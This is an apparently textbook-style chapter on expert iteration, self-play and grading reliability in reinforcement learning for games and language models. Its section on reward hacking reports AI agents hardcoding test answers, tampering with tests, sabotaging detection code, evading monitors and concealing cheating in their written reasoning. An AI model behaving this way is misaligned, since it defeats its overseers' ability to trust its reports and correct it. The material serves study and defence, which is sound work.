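A policy usually does better when it has time to look ahead or make several attempts. *Expert iteration* turns this advantage into training data. *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017) calls the slow procedure the expert and the fast network the apprentice:

1. The expert, a search program, uses the apprentice's suggestions to explore possible continuations, then picks an action.
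2. The apprentice trains to imitate the expert's choices.
3. The search runs again with the improved apprentice, so it explores better continuations and picks better actions.

In expert iteration, the apprentice learns by imitating an expert that improves along with it. *Policy Gradient Search* (2019) describes the method as a form of policy iteration in which each improvement is based on looking several steps ahead. AggreVaTe, by contrast, guarantees at most a one-step improvement on a fixed expert.

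With language models, repeated sampling can replace the search. Suppose a model solves 2 + 3 × 4 correctly 30 percent of the time, and a checker recognizes the right answer. If the model makes eight attempts, at least one is correct 94 percent of the time. The model and checker together are therefore a much better expert than the model alone, and training on the correct attempts moves the model toward that expert.

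### Go without human games

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser et al., 2017) described AlphaGo Zero, which started from random play. An earlier version, AlphaGo Lee, had learned first from human games before beating the champion Lee Sedol.

Its network looks at a position $s$ and gives a probability $p(a)$ for each move and a prediction $v$ of the result. Before each move, a search runs 1,600 simulations. Each simulation follows the moves with the highest value of

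$$Q(s,a)+c\,p(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

Here $N(s,a)$ counts how often the search has tried the move, $Q(s,a)$ is the average value of the positions the move led to, and $c$ is a constant. At first the search favors the moves the network rates highly, but the second term shrinks as a move gets more visits, so the choice depends increasingly on $Q(s,a)$.

Suppose the network gives moves A, B and C probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 percent, but B leads to better positions. The search might try them 300, 1,200 and 100 times. The network then trains toward those shares, which are 19, 75 and 6 percent. If $\pi_{\text{search}}$ stands for the shares and $z$ is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, the training loss is

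$$(z-v)^2-\sum_a\pi_{\text{search}}(a)\log p(a)+\text{(a penalty on large weights)}$$

The second term is the same logarithmic loss as in behavior cloning, with the search in place of a human expert.

Because AlphaGo Zero plays against itself, its opponent is always about as strong as it is. A beginner who only played champions would lose every game and learn little about which moves were better. A new network must win more than 55 percent of 400 games against the current best before it replaces that network in generating training games. An equally strong network would pass this test by luck only about 2 percent of the time, so the rule keeps most bad updates from affecting the training data.

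AlphaGo Zero overtook AlphaGo Lee after 36 hours. After three days and 4.9 million games, it beat AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to 0. Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design on human games and tested how well each network predicted professional play:

| Network | Professional moves predicted | Error in predicting the winner |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on human games | 54.3% | 0.207 |
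| Self-play for 3 days | 49.0% | 0.177 |
| Self-play for 40 days, larger network | 51.3% | 0.180 |

The human-trained network was better at predicting expert moves, but the self-taught player beat it within the first 24 hours of training. Agreement with experts is therefore a poor measure of strength once a learner can find moves that experts don't play. Comparing the two on predicting the winner is less fair, because that part of the human-trained network's loss had only a hundredth of the usual weight, to avoid overfitting.

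The larger AlphaGo Zero also beat AlphaGo Master, which had beaten top professionals 60–0, by 89 games to 11. AlphaGo Master used the same learning algorithm but started from human games. It also used handcrafted inputs, so the match doesn't show that starting from human games made it weaker.

Even after 40 days, the program still played much better with search than the network did alone. On the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about 75 percent of games, the network alone was rated 3,055 and the full program 5,185. The search could therefore still supply better moves for the network to imitate.

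AlphaGo Zero still relied on people for the exact rules of Go, which let it simulate any sequence of moves and score the result. Few tasks outside games come with a perfect simulator. AlphaGo Zero also used the fact that the rules stay the same when the board is rotated or reflected.

### Why StarCraft needed human replays

StarCraft II players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time, and they see only part of the map. A game takes thousands of actions, with about $10^{26}$ possibilities at each step. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes AlphaStar, which has no search to suggest better actions and has to discover them by playing.

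Vinyals and colleagues give an example of why learning without demonstrations is hard. Suppose a policy has learned to fight well with ground units. Building aircraft helps only after a long series of correct steps. If the policy builds them but uses them badly, it loses more games than before, so trial and error pushes it back to ground units.

AlphaStar began by imitating 971,000 replays by players in the top 22 percent. Reinforcement learning followed, with a KL penalty for moving away from the imitation policy. In some games, the program also earned extra reward for following a strategy taken from a human replay. Tests on one map, with limited training, gave these Elo ratings:

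| Use of human data | Elo |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation, without reinforcement learning | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning from the imitation policy | 1,020 |
| The same, with the KL penalty | 1,400 |
| The same, with rewards for following human strategies | 1,540 |

Without human data, AlphaStar did worse than the game's "Very Easy" bot (rated 418). Starting from human play accounts for only part of the improvement. Reinforcement learning alone raised the imitation policy's rating by 84 points. Adding a penalty for diverging from that policy raised it by another 380, probably because the penalty kept AlphaStar trying strategies it would otherwise have dropped.

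Self-play has another problem in StarCraft. Strategy A can beat B and B can beat C, while C beats A, so a learner that only plays its latest version may go around in circles. Vinyals and colleagues therefore kept a league of past versions and specialist opponents, and had the main agents play their hardest opponents most often. The probability of choosing opponent $B$ is proportional to

$$\big(1-P[\text{learner beats }B]\big)^p$$

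With $p=2$, the learner plays about 1, 28 and 71 percent of these games against opponents it beats 90, 50 and 20 percent of the time, respectively. Every agent in the league started from supervised learning (DeepMind, 2019). The final AlphaStar ranked above 99.8 percent of human players, while the version trained only by imitation ranked above 84 percent.

### Conventions that self-play cannot discover

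Suppose a robot and its copy learn to pass each other in a corridor. They may both learn to keep left or both to keep right, and either rule prevents collisions between them. If people in the building keep right, a robot that keeps left will run into them, and more practice with its copy won't reveal the problem.

*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) studied this problem in Diplomacy, a game in which seven players compete for 34 supply centers on a map of Europe. They move at the same time and can rarely win without helping each other along the way. In the no-press version, they can't talk, so they have to infer each other's intentions from the moves.

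In a balanced two-player zero-sum game, sound self-play methods converge to a strategy that doesn't lose on average against any opponent. No such guarantee holds when players need to cooperate. DORA, a program that learned without human data, was superhuman at a two-player version of Diplomacy but played the seven-player game poorly unless the other players were copies of itself.

The remedy was again a pull toward human play. Let $\tau$ be a policy that imitates human games and $u(\pi)$ the expected score of policy $\pi$. The program maximizes

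$$u(\pi)-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\tau)$$

If the values $Q(a)$ of the actions are fixed, the best policy is

$$\pi(a)\propto\tau(a)\,e^{Q(a)/\lambda}$$

Suppose people in some position support an ally 90 percent of the time and attack 10 percent of the time, but attacking is worth 0.05 more. The policy attacks 15 percent of the time with $\lambda=0.1$ and 94 percent with $\lambda=0.01$.

When Bakhtin and colleagues' agent, Diplodocus, predicts what players will do, it draws $\lambda$ from a range between 0.0001 and 0.1, which covers both humanlike and more calculating players. It usually chooses its own move with $\lambda=0.0001$. It therefore expects the others to follow human conventions but departs from those conventions itself when it gains by doing so.

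The table shows average scores in games among a varied group of programs. An equal share would be 14.3 percent, and the standard errors are about 1 point.

| Agent | Use of human games | Score |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | None | 13% |
| DNVI | Starting point only | 15% |
| BRBot | Trains against imitations of human players | 18% |
| DNVI-NPU | Starting point, and self-play keeps using the human-trained policy network | 20% |
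| Diplodocus-High | Pull toward human play throughout | 28% |
| Diplodocus-Low | The same, with a weaker pull for some simulated players | 29% |

In these games, starting from human play helped much less than continuing to steer the learner toward it during training. DNVI started by imitating people, but self-play moved it away from their conventions.

In a tournament of 200 games against people, each agent played 50. Diplodocus-High scored 27 percent on average and ranked first among the 43 participants with at least five games. Diplodocus-Low averaged 26 percent and BRBot 23 percent, while DORA averaged 13 percent and ranked 32nd. Because the standard errors were 3 or 4 points, Bakhtin and colleagues do not claim that Diplodocus is better than the best human players, or clearly better than BRBot, but the gap between Diplodocus and DORA is much too large to be noise.

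AlphaStar and Diplodocus use similar penalties for different reasons. AlphaStar used human data to help find winning strategies in StarCraft, though a longer search or more computation could in principle replace that data. Diplodocus used human data to learn how its partners in Diplomacy would behave, which it couldn't have learned from self-play.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero and R1

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, trained a language model to reason without showing it demonstrations. They trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero directly from a pretrained model, DeepSeek-V3 Base, using GRPO. The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct and in the required format. The model's accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics exam rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent.

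An earlier version of the paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), reports 10,400 updates, each on 32 questions with 16 answers per question, or about 5.3 million answers in total. The model's initial success rate was high enough for GRPO to work. On a question that a model solves 15.6 percent of the time, 16 attempts include at least one success 93 percent of the time. Most of that early success came from pretraining. Guo and colleagues likewise conclude that pretrained models have substantial potential for reasoning, and that bringing it out takes hard questions, a reliable verifier and enough computation.

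But R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. The reward was the same whatever language the model reasoned in, which resembles DORA's problem. The team began training the next model, R1, with supervised fine-tuning on a few thousand examples of readable, conversational reasoning. The table shows R1's scores during training. CNMO is a Chinese mathematics competition, IF-Eval tests whether a model follows instructions, and AlpacaEval measures how often a judge prefers the model's answers in open-ended conversation.

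| Model or stage | AIME | CNMO | IF-Eval | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9% | 88.1% | 46.6% | 24.7% |
| R1 after the starting examples | 59.0% | 58.0% | 71.7% | 50.1% |
| After reinforcement learning on reasoning | 74.0% | 73.9% | 72.0% | 55.8% |
| After fine-tuning on broader data | 78.1% | 77.3% | 78.1% | 62.1% |
| Final R1 | 79.8% | 78.8% | 83.3% | 87.6% |

The starting examples made the model much better at following instructions, but it was weaker than R1-Zero at mathematics until later training. The final R1 scored 1.9 points higher than R1-Zero on AIME but was still 9.3 points behind on CNMO. Demonstrations therefore helped more with the form of the answers than with the reasoning. Part of the gain in form came from rewards, including one for using a single language, which slightly lowered performance. In the last stage, the team also used reward models trained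 on preferences, but only for the final 400 of 1,700 updates, because longer use could lead to reward hacking.

### Imitating one's own correct answers

STaR, a 2022 method by Zelikman and colleagues, is a simple form of expert iteration for language models. A few worked examples in the prompt show the model how to write out its reasoning. The model attempts many questions, and the trainer keeps the solutions that reach the right answer. For questions the model got wrong, the trainer supplies the correct answer and the model writes reasoning that leads to it. The trainer then trains the original model on both sets of solutions and repeats the cycle. On common-sense questions, a 6-billion-parameter model reached 72.5 percent this way, compared with 60.0 percent when trained to give answers directly.

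ReST-EM, by Singh and colleagues, omits the step that reveals the answer. It samples many solutions to each problem, keeps those that pass a check, trains the original model on them, and repeats. On mathematics and programming problems, the method did better than fine-tuning on human-written solutions, though most of the programming gain came in the first round.

These methods are closely related to reinforcement learning. If the reward $r$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, the gradient of expected reward is

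$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y)\big]$$

If correct answers earn a reward of 1, wrong answers earn 0, and no baseline is subtracted, only correct answers contribute to the policy gradient. The first update on fresh samples therefore goes in the same direction as supervised fine-tuning on the correct ones. The two methods diverge once training reuses old samples. Filtering also favors easy problems. A problem that the model solves 90 percent of the time supplies nine times as many examples as one it solves 10 percent of the time, unless the trainer caps the number per problem.

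SPIN, a 2024 method by Zixiang Chen and colleagues, calls itself self-play but still takes demonstrations as its target. The previous version of the model answers each prompt in a fine-tuning dataset. The new version then trains to make the human answer $y$ more likely and the old model's answer $y'$ less likely, with the loss

$$\log\!\Big(1+e^{-\beta(\Delta(y)-\Delta(y'))}\Big),\qquad \Delta(y)=\log\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y)}$$

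where $\beta$ is a constant. Several rounds raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average on a set of benchmarks from 58.1 to 63.2. Once the old model's answers have the same distribution as the human ones, no further change can lower the average loss, so training stops. SPIN gets more out of a fixed set of demonstrations, but it doesn't aim to surpass them.

### Tasks the model sets for itself

R1-Zero learned without worked solutions but still needed questions with known answers. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) had the model write the questions too. Each task involves a program, an input and an output, such as a program that doubles a number, the input 7 and the output 14. The model has to predict the output, find an input that produces it, or write the program from several input-output pairs. Python runs each proposed program to get the correct output, rejects programs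 that fail, and checks the model's answers.

The same model proposes and solves the tasks. If $\bar r$ is its average success rate on a task, the reward for proposing that task is

$$r_{\text{propose}}=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if }\bar r=0\text{ or }1\\ 1-\bar r & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The model earns a reward of 0.875 for writing a task that it solves once in eight attempts, 0.5 for one it solves half the time, and 0 for an impossible one. As the model improves, it has to write harder tasks to earn the same reward.

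Absolute Zero raised the average mathematics and programming score of a 7-billion-parameter model specialized in programming from 40.2 to 50.4. The best competing model, which trained on 57,000 curated questions, scored 48.6, but it started from a general version of Qwen. When Absolute Zero started from the same version, it reached about 46.8, so curated questions did better in the fairer comparison.

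The gains also depended on what the model had learned in pretraining. Programming models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters gained 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points, respectively. An 8-billion-parameter Llama, which started at only 16.0, gained 3.2 points.

*Explorer-Zero* (Liu, Belli and colleagues, 2026) extended self-proposed tasks to longer work, such as errands that involve several apps. A model often can't tell in advance which tasks are possible in such an environment, so the proposer explores first, then carries out a task of its own and writes the instructions for it. The program records the final state and any intermediate steps that the proposer marks as subtasks. A solver then starts from the same initial state with only the instructions. Its reward is 1 if it reaches the final state, and otherwise the fraction of subtasks it completed.

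This partial credit helps when every attempt fails. If four attempts at a task with four subtasks complete one, two, two and three of them, their rewards are 0.25, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.75, so GRPO can still distinguish between them. If only full success earned a reward, all four would get 0.

The table shows success rates in a simulated household (ALFWorld), a science environment (ScienceWorld) and a set of apps (AppWorld). The models had 4 billion parameters, except for one on AppWorld that had 30 billion.

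| Training | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | AppWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.1% | 7.0% | 25.2% |
| Self-made tasks | 85.1% | 42.9% | 59.7% |
| Human-written tasks | 95.7% | 49.6% | 62.7% |
| Self-made, then human-written | 98.6% | 63.3% | 69.2% |

Training on self-made tasks gave most of the benefit of training on human-written ones, which had taken five months of human work for AppWorld. Training on both kinds did best, although it also used 200 more training steps than training on human-written tasks alone. On AppWorld, success was only 29.5 percent when the proposer wrote tasks without exploring. Exploration raised this to 45.8 percent, and subtasks accounted for the rest of the gain.

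*Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, a survey by Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026), found that most of this work involves tasks that a program can check. *SCOPE* (2026) extends the approach to open-ended tasks such as research and writing. A language model grades the answers against criteria for each task, so the result depends on the grader's reliability.

Yu and colleagues also measured the variety of the tasks that models propose, using a score that estimates the number of distinct kinds of task in a set. Without examples, the most varied model they tested scored 12.0 on 1,000 proposals. A prompt that drew on a whole pool of human-written tasks raised the score to 29.1, above the pool's own 20.0. A little human data can widen the range of tasks a model practices, even if the data contains no solutions. Self-training can also stall. A 7-billion-parameter mathematics model trained on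 its own unverified answers improved from 45.3 to 50.6 in three rounds, but further rounds added little or did harm.

### When a learner can do without demonstrations

None of these systems started from nothing:

| System | Demonstrations | Other human contributions |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | None | Exact rules and scoring, board symmetry |
| AlphaStar | 971,000 replays | The game, which decides who wins |
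| Diplodocus | Human games | The rules of Diplomacy |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | None after pretraining | Pretraining text, questions with answers |
| Absolute Zero | None after pretraining | Pretraining text, the Python interpreter |
| Explorer-Zero | None after pretraining | Pretraining text, ready-made environments |

A learner with few or no demonstrations first needs a way to judge results without an expert, such as exact rules or a program that checks answers. If it can also use the rules to simulate the results of an action, search can find better actions for it to imitate. Otherwise, it has to find them through its own attempts.

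A learner that trains on its own rollouts needs some successes from the beginning. A trainer can check for them by running the untrained policy on a sample of tasks. If it almost never succeeds, a few demonstrations, easier tasks or credit for partial progress may save a lot of computation. AlphaStar shows that a policy can win often and still miss better strategies, so the trainer should also check whether the policy keeps trying different ones.

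Practice has to get harder as the learner improves. Self-play makes this happen automatically in Go, but StarCraft needed a league of opponents, and Absolute Zero needed a reward for proposing hard but solvable tasks. In each case, the trainer can track how many tasks the learner solves, or opponents it beats, only some of the time. If that number shrinks, most of the practice has become too easy or too hard.

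Finally, success must not depend on human conventions that the reward leaves out. Testing the learner with copies of itself can't reveal this dependence, so its test partners have to be people or, if that is too expensive, policies that imitate them. If it does much worse with these partners than with its own copies, it needs human data, and the Diplomacy results suggest keeping its policy close to human play throughout training.

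## How reliable the grading of rollouts must be

AlphaGo Zero could use the rules of Go to score every game correctly, but few graders are that reliable. A unit test can pass a faulty program, and a model that scores essays can favor long ones. The harm from these errors depends on how often they happen, how good the learner already is, and whether it can learn to cause them.

### The same verifier, early and late

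Suppose a verifier accepts 95 percent of correct answers and 5 percent of wrong ones. If a model gets 5 percent of its attempts right, 2,000 attempts include 100 correct answers and 1,900 wrong ones. The verifier accepts 95 of each, so half of the accepted answers are wrong. If the model gets half of its attempts right, the verifier accepts 950 correct answers and 50 wrong ones, so only 5 percent of the accepted answers are wrong. In general, if $p$ is the model's success rate and the verifier accepts a share $t$ of correct answers and $f$ of wrong ones, then

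$$\text{share of accepted answers that are wrong}=\frac{(1-p)f}{pt+(1-p)f}$$

| Model's success rate | Accepted answers that are wrong |
|---|---|
| 1% | 84% |
| 5% | 50% |
| 20% | 17% |
| 50% | 5% |
| 90% | 0.6% |

A verifier that supplies good training data late in training can therefore supply bad data early on. At a success rate of 5 percent, the verifier must accept no more than about one wrong answer in 180 to keep errors below 10 percent of the accepted answers. Expert demonstrations may well be more accurate than the accepted rollouts this early in training.

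The pattern of grading errors determines whether they do lasting harm. If the grader misjudges a random 5 percent of answers, correct answers receive an average reward of 0.95 and wrong ones 0.05, so reinforcement learning moves the model in the right direction. A model that perfectly imitated the accepted answers would go from 5 percent correct to 50 percent after one round and 95 percent after two.

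Now suppose that all the false acceptances come from one trick, such as a program that prints the expected test outputs without computing anything. The trick makes up 5 percent of wrong attempts and always passes, so the verifier's error rates are the same as before. After one round, half of the model's answers are correct and half use the trick. Because correct answers pass only 95 percent of the time, their share then falls to 39 percent by round 10 and 7 percent by round 50. A model that starts at 50 percent correct needs almost 60 rounds before the trick becomes as common as correct answers, so a better starting policy delays this failure but doesn't prevent it.

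Grading errors are a particular risk on problems the model cannot solve, because every accepted answer is wrong. If the grader randomly accepts 5 percent of wrong answers, a group of eight wrong attempts has a 34 percent chance of containing at least one accepted answer. If exactly one is accepted, GRPO gives it an advantage of +2.65, as much as a correct expert solution would get.

### When judging is easier than generating

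For tasks without a verifier, developers often train a reward model on human comparisons. People see two answers, $y_1$ and $y_2$, and pick the better one. The reward model learns a score $r$ such that

$$P(y_1\text{ preferred})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(y_1)-r(y_2))}}$$

An answer that scores one point higher should win 73 percent of the time. In *online* preference tuning, the current policy writes new answers and the reward model grades them. *Offline* tuning skips the reward model and trains the policy directly on the recorded comparisons. A common offline method, DPO (direct preference optimization), uses the same kind of loss as SPIN, with the preferred answer in place of the human's and the rejected answer in place of the old model's.

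Online tuning usually works better than offline tuning, which is puzzling because the reward model's information about human preferences all comes from the same comparisons, and new samples from the policy add no human judgments. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove that the two methods lead to the same policy under ideal conditions, including perfect optimization and a reward model that can represent exactly the same set of preferences as the policy. They also prove that a variant of SPIN has the same average update as supervised fine-tuning, because its extra term, which lowers the probability of the model's own samples, averages to zero.

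In practice, they still found a gap. They trained Pythia language models to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO for both routes so that only the training data differed. For the online route, the policy wrote 25 summaries per post, and the reward model's highest- and lowest-ranked ones became a new training pair. With GPT-4o as the judge, the online route's win rate was 10 to 12 points higher, and the gap stayed roughly constant as they varied the number of human comparisons. They then tested several explanations:

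| Possible explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Online training does better at staying near the original model | Use the same penalty for both routes | The gap remained |
| Extra samples make optimization easier | Nearly triple the number of prompts | Almost no improvement |
| Reward models make better use of varied data | Use comparisons of one policy's answers only | Online training still improved the offline policy |
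| Reward models generalize better to new answers | Compare reward models with the scores implied by policies | They did, but they were also more accurate on familiar kinds of answers |

Swamy and colleagues conclude that the advantage arises because judging is simpler than generating. In a maze, a learner can grasp what counts as success from a few paths that reach the exit without crossing a wall, but to learn the best policy directly, it needs examples showing which way to turn in every cell. Training a reward model first and practicing against it limits the search to policies that are good by some simple standard. One piece of evidence is that reward models much smaller than the policy picked the best of its summaries about as well as reward models of the same size as the policy.

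If this explanation is right, the advantage should disappear when judging is as hard as generating. Swamy and colleagues tested this in two ways. The first test used two-word summaries, which require little planning, and online training raised the win rate by about 1 point at most. The second scored summaries with ROUGE-L, which measures how closely a summary matches the words and word order of a human-written reference. Judging by that standard requires knowing the reference, and a model that knows it can simply write it. Online training gave no improvement, although more offline training still helped a little. Both results support the explanation, but the experiments cover only summarization with fairly small models.

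Swamy and colleagues say that factors proposed in other studies may also contribute to the gap between online and offline tuning. Tang and colleagues credit the policy's own samples. Song and colleagues prove that offline methods need comparisons that cover more of the possible answers, because otherwise the policy can drift from the original model in ways that do not appear in the data. Adding a penalty for this drift, measured on fresh samples, narrowed the gap but did not close it. Tajwar and colleagues find that online methods do better when the answers with the highest reward lie outside the recorded comparisons. In that case, however, the reward model is also grading unfamiliar answers.

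### What happens when training pushes a reward model too far

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when a policy is trained against an imperfect reward model. Since human judgments are expensive, they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model instead and treated its scores as the true ones. They trained smaller reward models on its labels, then trained policies against the smaller models. During training, the policies' true scores rose and then fell, while their scores from the smaller models kept rising.

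Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and the original. For reinforcement learning, the true score followed the curve

$$R(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

and for best-of-$n$ sampling, which generates $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest score, it followed

$$R(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d)$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the methods and depend on the reward model. With illustrative values of $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.4$, the gain from reinforcement learning peaks at 1.8 at a KL of 20 and falls to zero by a KL of 148. Larger reward models and more comparisons delayed the decline, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A larger policy gained less from training but reached its peak at almost the same KL.

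Random error explains part of the gap. If a score is true quality plus independent noise, selecting high scores also selects for noise that happened to raise the score. When quality and noise have equal variance, only half of any gain in score is a gain in quality. But under Gao and colleagues' assumptions about the noise, true quality would keep rising, so the fall they observed must have another cause. A likely one is that the policy moves toward answers unlike those the reward model was trained on, where its errors are larger.

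DPO has the same problem even though it trains no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve used for reinforcement learning also fits the win rates of DPO and similar methods, with half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for answer length did not stop the decline in win rates and may have made it worse. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as length.

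### Refreshing the reward model

Suppose that in the first set of comparisons, longer summaries usually won because they contained more facts. The reward model learns to favor length, and the policy starts padding its summaries. The old comparisons contain no padded summaries, so they can't correct the mistake. If people compare the current policy's outputs, they will pick the concise summaries over the padded ones, and the reward model can learn the difference. DAgger collects expert labels in the learner's states for the same reason. Online tuning with an old reward model also uses the learner's states, but it grades them with a model trained on other outputs, so the mistake can persist.

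The curve for reinforcement learning gives a rough idea of the benefit. Suppose the trainer divides a total distance $d$ into $k$ equal stages and starts each with a fresh reward model as good as the first. If the distances and gains simply add up, the total becomes

$$d(\alpha-\beta\log d+\beta\log k)$$

With the same constants, one stage of length 6 gains 1.7, while two stages of length 3 gain 3.4. The formula overestimates the gain from many short stages, because it is unreliable near $d=0$ and improvements usually get harder to find. When no fresh comparisons are available, stopping early is the simpler protection, and DeepSeek's team limited R1's training on preference rewards for this reason.

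### Reward hacking in recent models

A capable model can exploit a grader deliberately. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) describes agents that write the answers to automated tests directly into their programs or tamper with the tests. Some reason openly about fooling the grader, even while citing instructions not to. The newest models may cheat less. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that OpenAI's and Anthropic's latest models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks.

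Learning to cheat can also change how a model behaves on other tasks. In a 2025 study, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, Anthropic researchers gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it by reinforcement learning on real programming tasks where those tricks worked. After learning to cheat, the model also misbehaved in unrelated tests. For example, when asked to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code 12 percent of the time. Telling the model during training that the tricks were acceptable prevented most of this other misbehavior, although the model kept using the tricks. Because the model had learned about the tricks from documents written for the experiment, the study does not measure how often cheating starts.

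Penalizing cheating helps only if the monitor catches enough violations. In *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, Baum (2026) analyzes agents that earn reward for completing a task and lose some when an imperfect monitor detects a violation. Suppose breaking a rule raises the chance of success from 40 to 90 percent, success adds 1 to the reward, and detection subtracts 2. If the monitor catches 40 percent of violations, breaking the rule changes the expected reward by 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3. If the agent learns to evade the monitor and the detection rate falls to 20 percent, the change is +0.1, and training favors violations. Training can therefore raise the verifier's error rate above 5 percent. Baum argues that a better monitor helps but doesn't remove the incentive to evade detection.

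Training pressure on a model's written reasoning can hide the model's cheating. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes an example from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). In a training run that put direct pressure on the reasoning, terms related to hacking became 61 percent less frequent, but features of solutions that suggest hacking became 26 percent more common. The share of hacks the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. In a similar run where the grader could not see the reasoning, the model mentioned hacks about as often at the end as at the start, so the pressure on the reasoning was probably the cause. This was one small run outside production, but it shows that less open discussion of cheating is poor evidence of less cheating.

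### A penalty for moving away from the demonstrator

A trainer who fully trusts neither the grades nor the demonstrations can use both by training with the objective that kept Diplodocus close to human play. The policy maximizes its expected reward minus $\lambda$ times its KL divergence from a model that imitates the demonstrator. For language models, the imitator is usually the model before reinforcement learning. The best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to the imitator's probability times $e^{r/\lambda}$, where $r$ is the answer's reward.

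Suppose a reward model gives ordinary answers 0, good answers 1, and a worthless answer that exploits a flaw in the grading 2:

| | Ordinary | Good | Exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitator | 79.99% | 20% | 0.01% |
| Policy with $\lambda=0.5$ | 35.0% | 64.7% | 0.2% |
| Policy with $\lambda=0.2$ | 2.4% | 90.8% | 6.7% |
| Policy with $\lambda=0.1$ | Under 0.01% | 8.3% | 91.7% |

A strong KL penalty keeps the policy from using much of the reward model's information, and a weak one lets the policy come to rely on the exploit. The best weight depends on how rare the exploit is under the imitator, which the trainer seldom knows. If the imitator gave the exploit zero probability, any $\lambda$ above zero would keep the policy from using it. But in Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty did not make the reward model harder to exploit. At a given KL from the original model, the true score was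 the same with or without the penalty, so the penalty acted like early stopping. They caution that this result may depend on the training settings.

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) identifies a deeper weakness in the KL penalty, which keeps the policy close to the imitator but may not keep it close to the demonstrator. Suppose the demonstrator faces some situation 1,000 times and never takes action X. Those observations don't rule X out, so an imitator might reasonably give it a probability of 1 in 1,000. A policy that always takes X then has a KL of ln 1,000, or about 6.9, from the imitator, but an infinite KL from the demonstrator if the demonstrator would never take X.

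In a new situation, the imitator has even less reason to rule anything out, and a careful one will give simple behaviors more probability than complicated ones. Cohen and colleagues prove that when something unprecedented happens, some policy can earn nearly the maximum reward while its total KL divergence from an ideal imitator stays limited. The limit depends on the length of the shortest program that can describe the reward, the event and a few other quantities, and not directly on the number of demonstrations. More demonstrations only make simple unprecedented events rarer, and do so extremely slowly.

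The experiment used Mixtral, an open language model, to write both sides of a conversation between a teacher and a student. Reinforcement learning then trained the teacher to get replies with positive sentiment, with a hard limit of 10 or 20 on the total KL divergence from Mixtral over a 256-token conversation. The teacher learned to write nothing, and the student then often wrote nothing either, which the sentiment model scored as neutral, at 0.5 out of 1. Most of the KL divergence came from the first few silences. After those, Mixtral also assigned a high probability to more silence, so staying silent added almost no further divergence.

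GPT-3.5 rated the original model's conversations better than the trained teacher's 85 percent of the time with a KL limit of 10 and 89 percent with a limit of 20. A KL of 10 can turn a behavior with a probability of 1 in 22,000 into a certainty. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real conversation in 22,000 has a teacher who repeatedly answers with silence, so the policy had probably moved further from real people than from Mixtral. They recommend measuring KL over the whole conversation, because the average per token falls the longer the policy repeats a bad behavior that adds little KL per token.

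The theorem concerns an idealized imitator that nobody can build, and the experiment produced a teacher that was rude but not dangerous. Still, the experiment shows the central step of the argument in a real model. The proposed remedy is an imitator that keeps several plausible models of the demonstrator and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If three models give an ordinary action probabilities of 70, 65 and 60 percent, it gets 60. If they give X probabilities of 1, 0.5 and 0 percent, it gets 0. The probabilities then add up to less than 1, and the learner uses the remaining probability to ask a person for help. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021) proves that events that are very unlikely under the demonstrator stay unlikely under this kind of imitator, and that requests for help become rarer. No one has yet found a practical way to do this for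 a large language model.

### Signs that the grading has failed

The training score keeps rising during over-optimization, so it can't be used to detect the problem. A trainer needs a second grader that never affects training, such as a hidden set of tests or regular human comparisons. If the training score rises over several checkpoints while the second score falls, the policy is exploiting the training grader. A second reward model trained on the same comparisons as the first is a weaker check, because it may share the first model's errors.

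Reading a sample of accepted answers gives a direct estimate of what share are wrong. If 5 of 100 are wrong, the estimate is 5%, with a standard error of about 2 percentage points. Reading rejected answers is also useful. If correct ones are rejected for the same reason, such as writing 14.0 instead of 14, training is rewarding a format.

Tasks with no legitimate solution can be used to measure undetected cheating, because every pass is false. If a model passes 10 of 200 such tasks early in training and 30 later, its rate of undetected cheating on them has risen from 5 to 15 percent. After cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic added a hacking exercise of this kind to its pre-release checks because its earlier audits had not revealed how severe the models' misalignment was.

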